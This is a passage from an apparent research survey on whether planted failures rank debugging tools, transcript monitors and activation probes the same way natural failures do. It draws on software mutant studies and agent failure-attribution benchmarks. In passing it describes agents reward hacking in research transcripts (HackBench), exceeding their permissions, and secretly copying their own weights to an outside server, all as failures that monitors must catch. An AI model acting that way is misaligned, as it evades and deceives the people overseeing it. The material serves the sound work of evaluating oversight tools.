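Single-line faults did not agree best with the artificial ones, although they look most like them. This is a reason not to judge a planted failure by its outward resemblance to a natural one. Pearson and colleagues found no significant correlation for any of the three types when they ranked the tools by pairwise wins, so even the 0.68 is uncertain.

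### A use for which artificial faults worked

Artificial faults, which engineers call mutants, have done better at measuring the quality of tests. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants to study whether a set of tests that catches more mutants also catches more real faults.

The first analysis used the tests that developers had written to expose each real fault. For 73% of the faults, adding such a test to the existing ones also caught more mutants. Another 10% would have needed better rules for generating mutants, and 17%, mostly mistakes in the design of an algorithm, did not correspond to any simple edit.

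They then compared 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests. For each real fault, they estimated the chance that a set that caught it would have a higher mutant score than a set that missed it. When they counted only mutants in code that both sets ran, this chance averaged between 66% and 81%, depending on the program, compared with 50% for random scores.

One likely reason for the better result is that thorough tests catch more faults of every kind, whereas each fault-locating tool depends on particular features of a fault. Just and colleagues warned that it was unclear whether their result applied to such tools, and several of them later worked on the study by Pearson and colleagues.

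### Tools that decide which tests to run first

Two studies from 2018 compared tools that order tests so that faults show up early. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, ran eight such tools on 357 real faults and more than 35,000 mutants, and scored each tool by how early in the sequence its tests caught the faults.

Tau between the tools' rankings on mutants and on real faults was only 0.14. A method that always picks the test covering the most code not yet covered ranked first on mutants and last on real faults. It was in seven of the 12 pairs of tools that changed order, and without it tau would be 0.52. But the differences between tools on real faults were not statistically significant, so its last place may be partly due to chance.

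When Luo and colleagues also accounted for the running time of each test, tau rose to 0.57. Agreement between two testbeds can therefore depend heavily on the measure, even with the same tools and faults.

They also tried to make the mutants more realistic by removing trivial and redundant ones. The full set overestimated the tools' scores on real faults by about 20%, while the reduced set underestimated them by only about 3%. Yet tau, excluding running time, fell from 0.14 to −0.07. So planted failures can match the average difficulty of natural ones and still rank the tools badly.

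Agreement was better where the mutants resembled the program's actual bugs. For real faults with a counterpart among the mutants, tau was 0.71 in the Closure compiler but −0.14 in Joda-Time, a library for handling dates. Luo and colleagues found that many bug fixes in Closure changed conditions, as mutants often do. Fixes in Lang, a library where agreement was also poor, tended to involve more complex changes, such as handling errors.

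Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018), in *Using Controlled Numbers of Real Faults and Mutants*, compared four tools for ordering tests with a random order. The method that had performed best on mutants in the other study beat the random order in 66% to 80% of comparisons on mutants, depending on the program, but in only 37% to 58% on real faults. On average, 57 tests could expose each mutant, but only three could expose each real fault. Most mutants were therefore easy to detect, like a needle that makes an agent fail on every run.

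These studies don't provide independent evidence, because all of them, including those by Pearson and Just, use real faults from Defects4J. If its bugs are unusual, every comparison could be biased in the same way.

### Programs that search for bugs

There is less evidence about tools that search for unknown bugs, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to make it fail. According to *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021), the fuzzer QSYM found 82 times more synthetic bugs than the older AFL on one benchmark, but detected only 26% of the real bugs in a test suite from Google.

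Tools that look for bugs by reading code also tend to do worse on real bugs. Pearson and colleagues cite an earlier test in which five such tools averaged 46% accuracy on synthetic bugs and 20% on real ones. These averages don't show whether the tools ranked in the same order on both kinds of bug.

Researchers continue to use artificial bugs for these comparisons. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) evaluate fuzzers on mutants, expecting tests that miss mutants to miss real bugs too. Just and colleagues' results give this some support, but for sets of tests rather than for fuzzers.

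### Where the analogy fails

The labels in the software studies are much more reliable than those for most natural failures of language models. A developer had fixed each bug, and a test that failed before the fix passed afterwards. Three of the researchers had also removed unrelated changes from the fixes. Labels for agent failures are often disputed, and errors in them would lower the measured agreement between planted and natural rankings even if planting had no effect.

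Programs are also more predictable than agents. A faulty program usually fails the same test every time, so one run is enough to show that an artificial fault has an effect, whereas planted needles need repeated runs.

However, planted needles could match natural failures more closely than Pearson and colleagues' artificial bugs matched real ones. Those bugs were all single edits, but a tester can write a needle that has two parts or copies a natural cause word for word.

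The biggest difference is that all seven tools Pearson and colleagues tested apply fixed formulas to test results. None learns from examples, so none could pick up a tester's style as a probe might, and none reads the code for meaning as a monitor reads a transcript. The results therefore apply most directly to attribution methods, especially those that remove text and measure what changes. They give little evidence about whether probes and monitors would keep their ranks.

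## Results from agent transcripts with injected and natural errors

Unlike the software studies, studies of agent transcripts cover monitors and tools that learn from examples. These studies deal with failure attribution, which usually means finding the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DeFA* in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared the lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The error is labeled at step 16 because the retrieved ranking was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

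### One injected set and four natural ones

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made from successful runs. It tests every label by replaying the run exactly up to the chosen step, injecting the error there, and keeping the result only if the task then fails.

Who&When has 184 natural failures in two subsets, Algorithm and Handcrafted, named for how the agent systems were built. In the Algorithm subset, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each task. In the Handcrafted subset, according to Jin and colleagues, people designed the agent system, Magentic-One, which then failed on its own. Zheng and colleagues misread the name when they describe the Handcrafted transcripts as designed by human annotators.

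*Seeing the Whole Elephant* presents TraceElephant, another collection of natural failures. It contains the 220 failed runs from three agent systems that attempted 380 tasks without interference. Two of the systems are again CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, and the tasks come from the same two benchmarks as Who&When's.

TraceElephant uses a slightly different labeling rule. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, the label goes to the failed check, because the run could still have been saved up to that point. A tool that always traces a mistake back to its origin would lose credit in such cases.

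Jin and colleagues tested the same tools on *Who&When Pro* and on these natural sets. The median lengths in the table come from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, which counts every turn. The length for the injected set is an average.

| Test set | Origin of the failures | Runs tested | Typical length | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who&When Pro*, text runs | Injected | 1,251 | 6 steps | 26% |
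| Who&When, Algorithm | Natural | 124 | 10 turns | 16% |
| Who&When, Handcrafted | Natural | 58 | 32 turns | 6% |
| TraceElephant, Captain | Natural | 85 | 13 turns | 13% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic | Natural | 90 | 28 turns | 6% |

Most of these transcripts are short. The injected runs average 1,906 tokens, and the longest has 23,786. Most of the failures are wrong answers or failed tasks rather than broken safety rules. The comparison is therefore evidence about planted and natural failures in general, but only indirect evidence about agents that forget a rule given 60,000 tokens earlier.

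### The tools

Eleven entries in Jin and colleagues' tables have scores on all five sets. Six of these are monitors, which come from running three language models in two ways. Each model either reads the whole transcript at once or reads it step by step, stopping at the first step it judges to contain a decisive error.

MASPrism needs no training. It runs a small language model over the transcript and treats the steps whose wording the model predicts least well as symptoms. It then uses the model's attention weights to trace those symptoms back to earlier steps. This makes it the closest of the eleven to an attribution method, although it traces how a separate model processes the transcript, not how the agent produced its output.

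ReCast, Jin and colleagues' own tool, is a probe that takes activations from eight layers of a language model and compares each step with the average step of successful runs. It then passes the whole sequence to a small network trained to rank the labelled step first. OAT also uses activations but trains only on successful runs. It learns how activations normally change from step to step and flags the step that departs most from its prediction.

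StepFinder and ASCon are small neural networks trained on labelled failures. StepFinder converts each step's text and the agent's name into vectors and looks for a pattern across the run. ASCon also uses the order in which the agents acted.

The comparison leaves out CHIEF and *AgenTracer* (2025), which have no score on the injected set. CHIEF has a language model build a graph of causes. *AgenTracer*'s training data combine errors injected into successful runs with natural failures located by trying corrections.

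### How the orders compare

The table gives each tool's Hit@1 in percent, with its rank among the eleven in brackets.

| Tool | Injected | Algorithm | Handcrafted | Captain | Magentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCast | 91.4 (1) | 45.4 (1) | 33.3 (1) | 35.7 (1) | 27.0 (1) |
| ASCon | 82.7 (2) | 26.3 (8) | 21.8 (2) | 31.0 (2) | 25.9 (2) |
| StepFinder | 69.8 (3) | 22.8 (9) | 19.0 (4=) | 27.8 (4) | 19.3 (3) |
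| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6 (4) | 32.0 (4) | 19.0 (4=) | 29.4 (3) | 15.9 (6) |
| Step by step, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2 (5) | 29.8 (5) | 21.3 (3) | 23.9 (6) | 11.1 (7) |
| Step by step, Qwen3.5-27B | 60.3 (6) | 32.3 (3) | 17.2 (7) | 25.9 (5) | 18.9 (4) |
| All at once, GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3 (7) | 27.4 (6) | 18.4 (6) | 14.9 (8) | 8.1 (9) |
| All at once, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.0 (8) | 22.0 (10) | 10.3 (8) | 12.5 (9) | 9.6 (8) |
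| All at once, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.1 (9) | 26.6 (7) | 3.4 (11) | 7.1 (10) | 4.4 (11) |
| OAT | 16.5 (10) | 9.7 (11) | 5.2 (9=) | 3.5 (11) | 17.4 (5) |
| MASPrism | 10.9 (11) | 33.9 (2) | 5.2 (9=) | 18.8 (7) | 7.8 (10) |

Jin and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but these scores imply the following values of Spearman's rho.

| | Algorithm | Handcrafted | Captain | Magentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
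| Injected | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm | – | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Handcrafted | | – | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Captain | | | – | 0.73 |

The injected order is close to the natural order on three of the four sets. The exception is Algorithm, whose order also differs from those of the other natural sets. It is only moderately similar to Captain's, even though the same program assembled the agents for both and the tasks came from the same benchmarks. The difference between planted and natural failures therefore can't fully explain Algorithm's unusual order. Length doesn't explain it either, since Algorithm's runs are the closest in length to the injected ones.

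Much of the disagreement may be noise. Nine of the eleven tools scored between 22% and 34% on Algorithm. If those nine were equally good and made independent errors, their scores on a sample of 124 cases would still have a variance of about 16 squared percentage points, close to the actual 17. The data therefore separate ReCast at the top and OAT at the bottom, but provide little evidence about the order of the nine in between.

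Chance probably also raised the observed correlation of 0.93 somewhat. With only 58 Handcrafted failures, even two testbeds whose true agreement was perfect would typically show a correlation of about 0.86.

MASPrism contributes most to the low figure for Algorithm, where it moves from last place to second. Its method may be poorly suited to the injected runs. If the injected step is the most surprising one, MASPrism searches the steps before it for a cause, and the average run has only six steps. Always naming the first step is right in 7% of the injected runs, against 16% on Algorithm, so a bias towards early steps lowers accuracy more on the injected set.

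### Checking the result against the confounds

Several features of the comparison could inflate or reduce the agreement. The table shows rho between the injected order and each natural order, recalculated after removing some entries.

| Tools compared | Algorithm | Handcrafted | Captain | Magentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Without MASPrism | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
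| Without ReCast | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| One entry per method (7) | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Only tools clearly above chance on the injected set (7) | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Without the three tools trained on labelled steps (8) | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

ReCast ranks first everywhere, which raises every correlation. Its developers ran the comparison, and developers usually know how to get the best results from their own tool. Without ReCast, the agreement on Algorithm disappears, but the other three correlations fall only slightly.

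The six monitor entries are two methods with three models each. Averaging the three models' scores for each method leaves seven entries and barely changes the agreement. The agreement also holds among the seven tools that clearly beat random guessing on the injected set, so it doesn't come only from separating tools that work from tools that guess.

Training is a bigger concern. For the injected set, the tools ReCast, StepFinder and ASCon learned from 5,006 other failures from the same benchmark. Jin and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split, but the same procedure produced the errors on both sides. Xu and Gao's word-based classifier found every planted error in one agent system from this benchmark, so the trained tools may have learned to recognize the injections.

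For the natural sets, Jin and colleagues retrained ReCast, ASCon and StepFinder on 1,496 natural failures of CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three language models labelled these failures by vote, and people reviewed the 384 runs that had no majority. The three tools therefore had suitable training data both times, which helps explain why ReCast and ASCon rank near the top in seven of the eight natural results, and StepFinder in most of them. Without these tools, agreement on Magentic drops to 0.45.

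The comparison doesn't test training a tool on planted failures and then using it on natural ones, which a team with only planted failures would have to do.

A team that couldn't use ReCast would have chosen ASCon from the injected results. ASCon was also the best remaining tool on Handcrafted, Captain and Magentic. But on Algorithm, MASPrism found 7.5 percentage points more of the causes than ASCon, although a gap that size could easily be chance with 124 cases.

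### The same failures can give two orders

Jin and colleagues found that reading transcripts step by step worked better than reading them all at once, for all three models and on all five sets. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports the opposite on TraceElephant, where reading all at once found the right step in 29.4% of the CaptainAgent failures and reading step by step found it in 22.4%. For Magentic-One, the figures were 25.2% and 20.9%.

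The failures are almost the same in both studies, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran the monitors. They used different models and prompts, and probably different versions of the transcripts. TraceElephant records everything each agent received, such as its instructions and the messages from other agents, whereas Who&When records only what the agents wrote. When TraceElephant removed the inputs and the system description, the accuracy of reading the transcript all at once fell from 28% to 16%. TraceElephant also judges that developers couldn't reliably locate the error from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

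A low correlation between an injected and a natural set can therefore result from information missing from the transcripts. If a tester plants failures in complete logs but collects natural ones from partial logs, the two sets differ in log completeness as well as in the source of the failures.

### Eight monitors with the same model

Deng and colleagues' study avoids the training problem because none of its eight tools needed training on either set. All eight are monitors, so the study compares methods within one family. They include monitors that read the whole transcript at once, monitors that read it step by step, and monitors that use binary search, which repeatedly halves the transcript.

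The other five use more elaborate procedures. *AgentRx* (2026), for example, turns tool descriptions and policies into rules, checks each step against them and passes the violations to a language model, which picks the critical step. Deng and colleagues' tool, DeFA, maps which earlier steps each step took information from and traces errors back along those links.

Deng and colleagues ran every tool with each of three language models on all 184 Who&When failures and on 300 injected failures from *Who&When Pro*. The table gives the implied values of rho for naming the exact step and the range of scores among the seven tools other than DeFA.

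| Model behind the tools | Rho, all 8 tools | Rho without DeFA | Range on natural failures | Range on injected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 18–44% | 64–72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.73 | 0.60 | 15–39% | 66–72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | −0.11 | −0.67 | 16–42% | 64–72% |

DeFA ranked first in all six comparisons. For the other seven tools, agreement between the injected and natural rankings ranges from moderate to strongly negative, depending on the model. Their scores on the injected set are so close together that, with 300 cases, the spread is about what chance would produce among seven equally good tools. The natural failures separate the tools much better, despite being fewer.

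With Qwen3.8-Max, the bunching would have led to choosing a much weaker method. Excluding DeFA, reading all at once and reading step by step tied for first on the injected failures at 71.7%. On the natural failures, they found 15.8% and 23.4% of the errors respectively, while CockpitHAT, which ranked fourth of the seven on the injected set, found 42.4%. With the other two models, the method that scored highest on the injected failures came within a percentage point of the best score on the natural ones.

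Single-agent runs probably contribute to the bunching. Deng and colleagues included them when scoring steps, but *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which also uses *Who&When Pro* to test failure attribution, leaves them out because results on them are "nearly saturated".

The simplest monitor, which reads the transcript all at once, also missed the correct step by just one in many natural failures. With GLM-5.2, it named the exact step in 17.9% of natural failures but came within one step in 46.7%. Allowing the same margin raised DeFA's score only from 52.7% to 57.1%. The simplest monitor's much larger gain suggests that some of its misses came from how the model counted steps, not from a wrong diagnosis.

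Accepting an answer within one step raises rho from 0.59 to 0.85 for GLM-5.2, lowers it from 0.73 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and leaves it near zero for Qwen3.8-Max.

Scores on the same benchmark can also differ greatly between studies. Reading the whole transcript at once found 21% to 33% of the injected errors in Jin and colleagues' tests and 68% to 72% in Deng and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and selected runs differently, and Deng and colleagues followed the benchmark's official scoring, which accepts more than one answer for some runs. The method looks hardly better than guessing in the first study but performs about as well as far more complex tools in the second.

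### A third comparison, with less retraining

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compares nine tools on the four sets of natural failures and on CORRECT-Error, a collection of 2,226 failures. CORRECT-Error probably consists of injected errors, and the following figures are relevant to planted failures only if it does.

| Model behind the tools | Algorithm | Handcrafted | Captain | Magentic |
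|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

This study trained OAT and StepFinder on data that their developers had released and used the same trained versions on every test set. Agreement is lower than on the three sets where Jin and colleagues found it to be high, as would be expected if matched training had raised agreement there. But the tools, models and failures also differ between the two studies, so training isn't the only possible reason.

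SOAP, the tool the paper proposes, came first on every set. Its developers chose its settings separately for each set using some labelled failures, but ran the other tools with the settings their papers recommend. The natural test samples are also small, because half of each set went to building and tuning SOAP, which leaves 29 Handcrafted failures per split.

Binary search changed rank the most. With Qwen3.5-9B, it found 59.9% of the errors in CORRECT-Error, just behind SOAP, but only 2.7% on Algorithm and 0.8% on Captain, where it came last. The position of the errors may be the reason, because a model that always chooses the same half will end up at the first or last step whatever the transcript contains. In two of the seven parts of CORRECT-Error, the median run has only two turns, so always choosing the same half could be right about half the time.

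A tool's rank can also differ between injected sets. OAT ranked second or third of nine on CORRECT-Error, but tenth of eleven on *Who&When Pro*, where it did worse than random guessing. A tester might have recommended or discarded OAT depending on which set they used.

### Training on planted errors and testing on natural ones

Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, ran the test missing from Jin and colleagues' comparison. They trained a small network, AFANet, on artificial errors from the Aegis benchmark. AFANet represents a conversation as a graph of turns and scores each agent by the wording and position of its turns. The team then tested it on new Aegis conversations and on the natural failures in Who&When, alongside 21 language-model entries, nine of them fine-tuned.

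The task was to name the faulty agents and the type of error, not the step where it occurred. AFANet's F1 for naming agents was 74.2% on the artificial errors, ranking second of the 22 entries, but 37.9% on the natural failures, ranking 20th.

Other trained entries also dropped in rank. The top four on the artificial errors had all been trained this way, and they ranked 7th, 20th, 14th and 17th on the natural failures. The table gives rho between the two rankings.

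| Entries | Rho between artificial and natural orders |
|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.29 |
| 12 language models without this training | 0.72 |
| 10 trained entries, including AFANet | −0.42 |

Language models without special training kept roughly the same order on injected and natural errors, while the trained entries tended to reverse theirs. This result fits the prediction that a tool trained on one planting recipe will fall furthest on natural failures, and it comes from a different set of tools than Xu and Gao tested.

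The figures are rough because some entries are the same model run twice. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B scored 76.5% on the artificial errors in the original Aegis results, which ranks first, but 41.0% when Li and colleagues reproduced it, which ranks ninth. The choice of measure also matters. When scored on naming the type of error instead of the agent, AFANet came second on both the artificial and the natural failures.

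## Choosing a tool when the orders differ

If planted and natural failures rank the tools differently, a team still has to choose one. Rank agreement is a poor guide because it counts every pair of tools, including tools the team would never use. Regret measures how much worse the chosen tool performs than the best one available.

### How regret differs from rank agreement

If $s_i$ is the score of tool $i$ on natural failures and $w$ is the tool that won on planted ones, then

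$$\text{regret}=\max_i s_i-s_w$$

The table gives natural scores for five invented tools in two cases. The planted test ranked them A, B, C, D, E both times.

| | Top two swapped | Bottom four reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 31% |
| C | 30% | 32% |
| D | 20% | 33% |
| E | 10% | 34% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Regret | 30 points | 0 points |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 12 points | 2 points |

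In the first case, the orders nearly match, but choosing the planted winner loses 30 points. In the second, the planted winner is still the best tool even though the orders mostly disagree. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026), a study of methods for shrinking neural networks, proves that rank agreement does not limit this loss. For example, swapping only the best two of 11 candidates gives a tau of 0.96, however far apart their scores are.

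*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the measure in the last row to compare simulated tests with real ones. For each tool, it takes the largest gap on natural failures between that tool and any other that the planted test ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all the tools. Viola (2026) proves in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that if the planted test has a single winner, regret can't exceed this average times half the number of tools. That limits regret to 30 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

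In the software tests by Pearson and colleagues, Metallaxis ranked first on artificial faults. On real faults, its users would read an average of 7.53% of a program's statements before reaching the fault, compared with 4.04% for DStar. In a program of 10,000 statements, choosing Metallaxis would mean reading about 350 more. But for a developer who reads only ten statements, the two tools were equally useful.

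In Jin and colleagues' agent tests, choosing ReCast led to no regret on any of the four natural sets, even Algorithm, where rho was only 0.22. Without ReCast, choosing ASCon would have led to a regret of 7.5 points on Algorithm and none on the other three sets.

These figures cover only the tools tested on both kinds of failure. CHIEF beat ASCon by 13.4 points on Algorithm and 2.3 on Handcrafted, but it has no score on the injected set, so a team choosing from that set's results alone would miss it.

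With few natural failures, measured regret also tends to be too high, because the natural winner wins partly by luck. If nine equally good tools each had a 28% chance of finding each of 124 causes, the luckiest would score about 6 points above the average. ASCon's 7.5 points on Algorithm is not much more. A tester can avoid this bias by picking the natural winner on half the failures and measuring regret on the other half.

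### Checks on a disagreement

Before choosing between the two orders, a team should try to find out why they differ. The table lists checks roughly from least to most work.

| Question | What a yes implies for the choice |
|---|---|
| Could sampling error explain the difference? | Treat the leading tools as tied. Choose the one that costs less to run, or label more natural failures. |
| Does it disappear under another measure? | Choose by the measure that matches how staff will use the tool. |
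| Did training data or settings differ between the testbeds? | Run the version that the team will deploy on both testbeds, and use the new results. |
| Does it come from one type of failure? | Choose a tool for each type, or weight the types by how common and harmful they are. |
| Does it disappear when the needles are more natural? | Discard the simple needles and choose on the improved planted set. |

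If every answer is no, the tester should choose a tool by the ranking on natural failures, as long as rerunning a sample of those failures confirms their labels.

When two sets of transcripts rank monitors differently, the alarm threshold may be part of the reason. Quan and colleagues compared five monitors on two sources of long tool-use transcripts and four other sources. GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate on tool use, at 83.0%, but the least accurate on the other sources, at 73.6%. Part of this reversal probably came from the threshold, because all the monitors used the same one and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of harmless cases overall. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, GPT-5 Nano was only third on tool use. A team should set each monitor's threshold separately before concluding that one suits agent transcripts better.

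Training can also raise a tool's score on one testbed and lower it on another. Quan and colleagues held out one source at a time, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the rest, and tested it on the held-out source. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

A probe that does badly on natural failures may therefore be worth retraining and testing again. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes on Llama 3.3 70B beat prompted monitors only after training on samples from deployment. A team could add some natural failures to the probe's training data, as long as it scores the probe on different ones.

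### The case for each order

A team might reasonably trust the order from planted needles more, because the tester knows what went into each case, can make hundreds of them, and can include severe failures that are rare or haven't happened yet.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Aligning Autoresearch* when they built HackBench, which tests whether monitors can find reward hacks in long research transcripts. Agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and the natural hacks were of only a few types. The team therefore combined 41 natural cases with 128 in which a language model inserted hacking commands and updated the later outputs to match. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is labelled as a hack.

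Each of these advantages has a limit. Although the inserted commands were known, HackBench still needed two models to check that each one was a real hack and fitted the transcript, and people to settle disagreements. A larger sample reduces random error, but if the needles favor the wrong tool, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Planted cases also cover only failures that somebody thought of.

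The natural order has the advantage of coming from the kind of failure the team wants to diagnose. But those failures also depend on which model produced them, who was using it and how the failures were found. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for HackBench's natural hacks and was also one of the monitors tested, so the natural cases may favor it.

Rankings based on natural failures can also go out of date. Viola took one year's results for automatic measures of translation quality and calculated a limit on each measure's regret. The limit held on the next year's results in only 39 of 55 cases.

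On balance, a clear lead on natural failures should count for more than a lead on planted needles. A team can measure the noise in a natural sample and reduce it by labeling more cases, but adding planted cases can't correct a bias toward the wrong tool. When the natural result is unclear, the planted ranking is still useful, especially for tools that weren't trained on similar needles.

### Ways to choose

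The safest use of a planted test is to reject weak tools. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes using one test to pick a promising subset and a second to choose from it, and measures the regret that would remain if the second test always found the best candidate in the subset. By this measure, keeping the top two software tools on artificial faults would have cut regret from 3.5 to 0.7 percentage points, and keeping the top three would have removed it. For the agent tools without ReCast, keeping the top three would have left 1.9 points of regret on Algorithm.

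Rejecting a tool for a low score on injected failures can still be a mistake. A team would have dropped MASPrism on that basis, although it came second on Algorithm among the tools tested on both kinds of failure. Failing easy cases justifies rejecting a tool only if the reason it failed would also apply to natural failures. MASPrism did badly on short runs, and that reason may not apply to natural failures.

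Choosing a tool based on natural failures alone is sound if one tool clearly leads, the search for failures didn't rely on similar tools, and every candidate can process nearly all the cases. Many teams won't have enough natural failures for this.

A team can instead combine the two results, giving more weight to the more reliable one. For two tools, it averages their natural gap and their planted gap, with this weight on the natural gap:

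$$w_{\text{natural}}=\frac{V_{\text{planted}}+V_{\text{transfer}}}{V_{\text{natural}}+V_{\text{planted}}+V_{\text{transfer}}}$$

The first two variances come from sampling error. $V_{\text{transfer}}$ measures how much gaps between tools usually change from planted to natural failures. Without it, a large planted set would get nearly all the weight just for being large. Pooling the cases has the same problem. HackBench's overall scores, for example, weight every transcript equally, so injected cases determine 76% of each score.

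Suppose a monitor leads a probe by 10 points on natural failures, with a standard error of 11, and trails it by 15 points on planted ones, with a standard error of 2.5. If gaps typically change by 10 points between testbeds, the natural result gets 47% of the weight and the probe leads by 3 points overall. If they typically change by 20 points, the natural result gets 77% and the monitor leads by 4 points. Both combined leads are smaller than their standard errors. This method is useful only if the team can estimate the typical change from earlier comparisons.

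If the leading tools make different mistakes, the team may be able to combine them. Pearson and colleagues averaged the scores of a coverage tool and an editing tool. The combination put a faulty statement in its top five for 36% of real faults, against 30% for DStar and 29% for Metallaxis. On the AFTraj benchmark, GPT-4.1 and Xu and Gao's word-based classifier together found 128 of 163 errors, against 82 for either one alone. Staff would have to check two steps instead of one to find the extra errors.

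Two tools can also work in sequence, with a probe screening every run and a monitor reading only what the probe flags. Kramár and colleagues cite work in which such a system kept most of a language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. But the monitor can't recover anything the probe misses, so a probe that works only on needles would limit the whole system. Quan and colleagues found a similar effect when one model picked excerpts for another to judge. Qwen Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 on full transcripts to 0.879 on excerpts chosen by the weaker GPT-5 Nano.

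Choosing by failure type makes sense if the team can tell the type before it runs a tool, for example from the user's complaint. A planted test may be good enough for choosing a tool by type even when it would lead the team to the wrong tool overall. The table gives invented scores for two tools.

| | Planted: A | Planted: B | Natural: A | Natural: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored rules | 95% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
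| Outdated documents | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55% | 45% | 55% |

The planted test picks the right tool for each type. But if the types are equally common and the team wants only one tool, the planted average favors tool A, which does worse on natural failures. Viola proves that no measure based only on the order within each type can rule out this kind of mistake.

If the leading tools remain close, the team can label more natural failures, starting with those on which the tools disagree. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement and disagreement among candidate models, including image and text classifiers, to decide what to label. Across 26 tasks, this cut the labelling needed to find the best model by upwards of 70% compared with the previous best method.

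When two tools name the same step for a failure, labelling that failure can't change the gap between their Hit@1 scores. If they agree on 60 of 100 new failures, labelling the other 40 gives the exact gap for all 100. The team still needs labels for a random sample of the 60 to estimate either tool's score.

### Severe failures with no natural examples

A company might worry about an agent secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, even though nobody has found a case in the company's records. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and found no cases, they could be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, provided they would have recognized a case. At 10,000 runs a month, there could still be up to about ten cases a month.

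Planted failures are then the only direct test, so the company should plant them in several unrelated ways and, when testing on one method, leave that method's failures out of the training data. It should look at each tool's worst result as well as its average. Suppose a probe detects 95%, 90% and 40% of failures planted by three methods, and a monitor detects 75%, 70% and 65%. The probe has the higher average, but the monitor is the safer choice because nobody knows which method most resembles a real case.

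Milder natural failures can provide a partial check. If a tool misses most cases in which agents exceed their permissions in small ways, a high score on planted weight theft is weak evidence that it would catch real weight theft. Because one missed case could do great harm, the company may also want to run two different tools and accept more false alarms.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 long runs a month, and about 100 of them fail without anyone noticing. The company tests three tools on 600 planted failures, 60 natural failures found through complaints and random audits, and 1,000 harmless runs. The table gives invented results.

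| | Attribution method | Probe | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures detected | – | 95% | 85% |
| Natural failures detected | – | 60% | 80% |
| Harmless runs flagged | – | 5% | 2% |
| First guess at the cause right, planted | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| First guess at the cause right, natural | 35% | 30% | 50% |
| Cost per run | $1.00 | $0.01 | $0.40 |

The company first needs a tool to monitor every run, which rules out the attribution method because it can't detect failures. The company estimates that an undetected failure costs $500 and checking an alarm costs $20.

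| Monthly cost | Probe, planted rates | Monitor, planted rates | Probe, natural rates | Monitor, natural rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected failures | $2,500 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Checking alarms | $11,800 | $5,660 | $11,100 | $5,560 |
| Running the tool | $100 | $4,000 | $100 | $4,000 |
| Total | **$14,400** | $17,160 | $31,200 | **$19,560** |

The planted results favor the probe by $2,760 a month, but the natural results favor the monitor by $11,640, which would be the company's monthly regret if it chose the probe.

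Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The monitor alone detected 18 of the natural failures and the probe alone detected 6. If the tools were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the monitor would occur about 1% of the time. The probe had trained on needles like those in the planted test, so the company retrains it on more varied data. It then detects 65% of natural failures, and its monthly cost falls to $28,800. The monitor still leads on every common type of failure, so the company chooses it.

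The monitor would be cheaper even if undetected failures cost nothing, because it raises about half as many alarms, so this choice doesn't depend on the $500 estimate. But if reading transcripts brought the monitor's cost above about $1.32 per run, the retrained probe would be cheaper.

Using the probe to screen runs for the monitor would cost nearly the same as using the monitor alone. Suppose a more sensitive setting of the probe sends the monitor 20% of harmless runs and 80% of failures, and the two tools together detect 68% of failures with 99 false alarms. The total cost would be $20,264. If the monitor's price rose to $1 per run, screening would cost $21,500, compared with $25,560 for the monitor alone.

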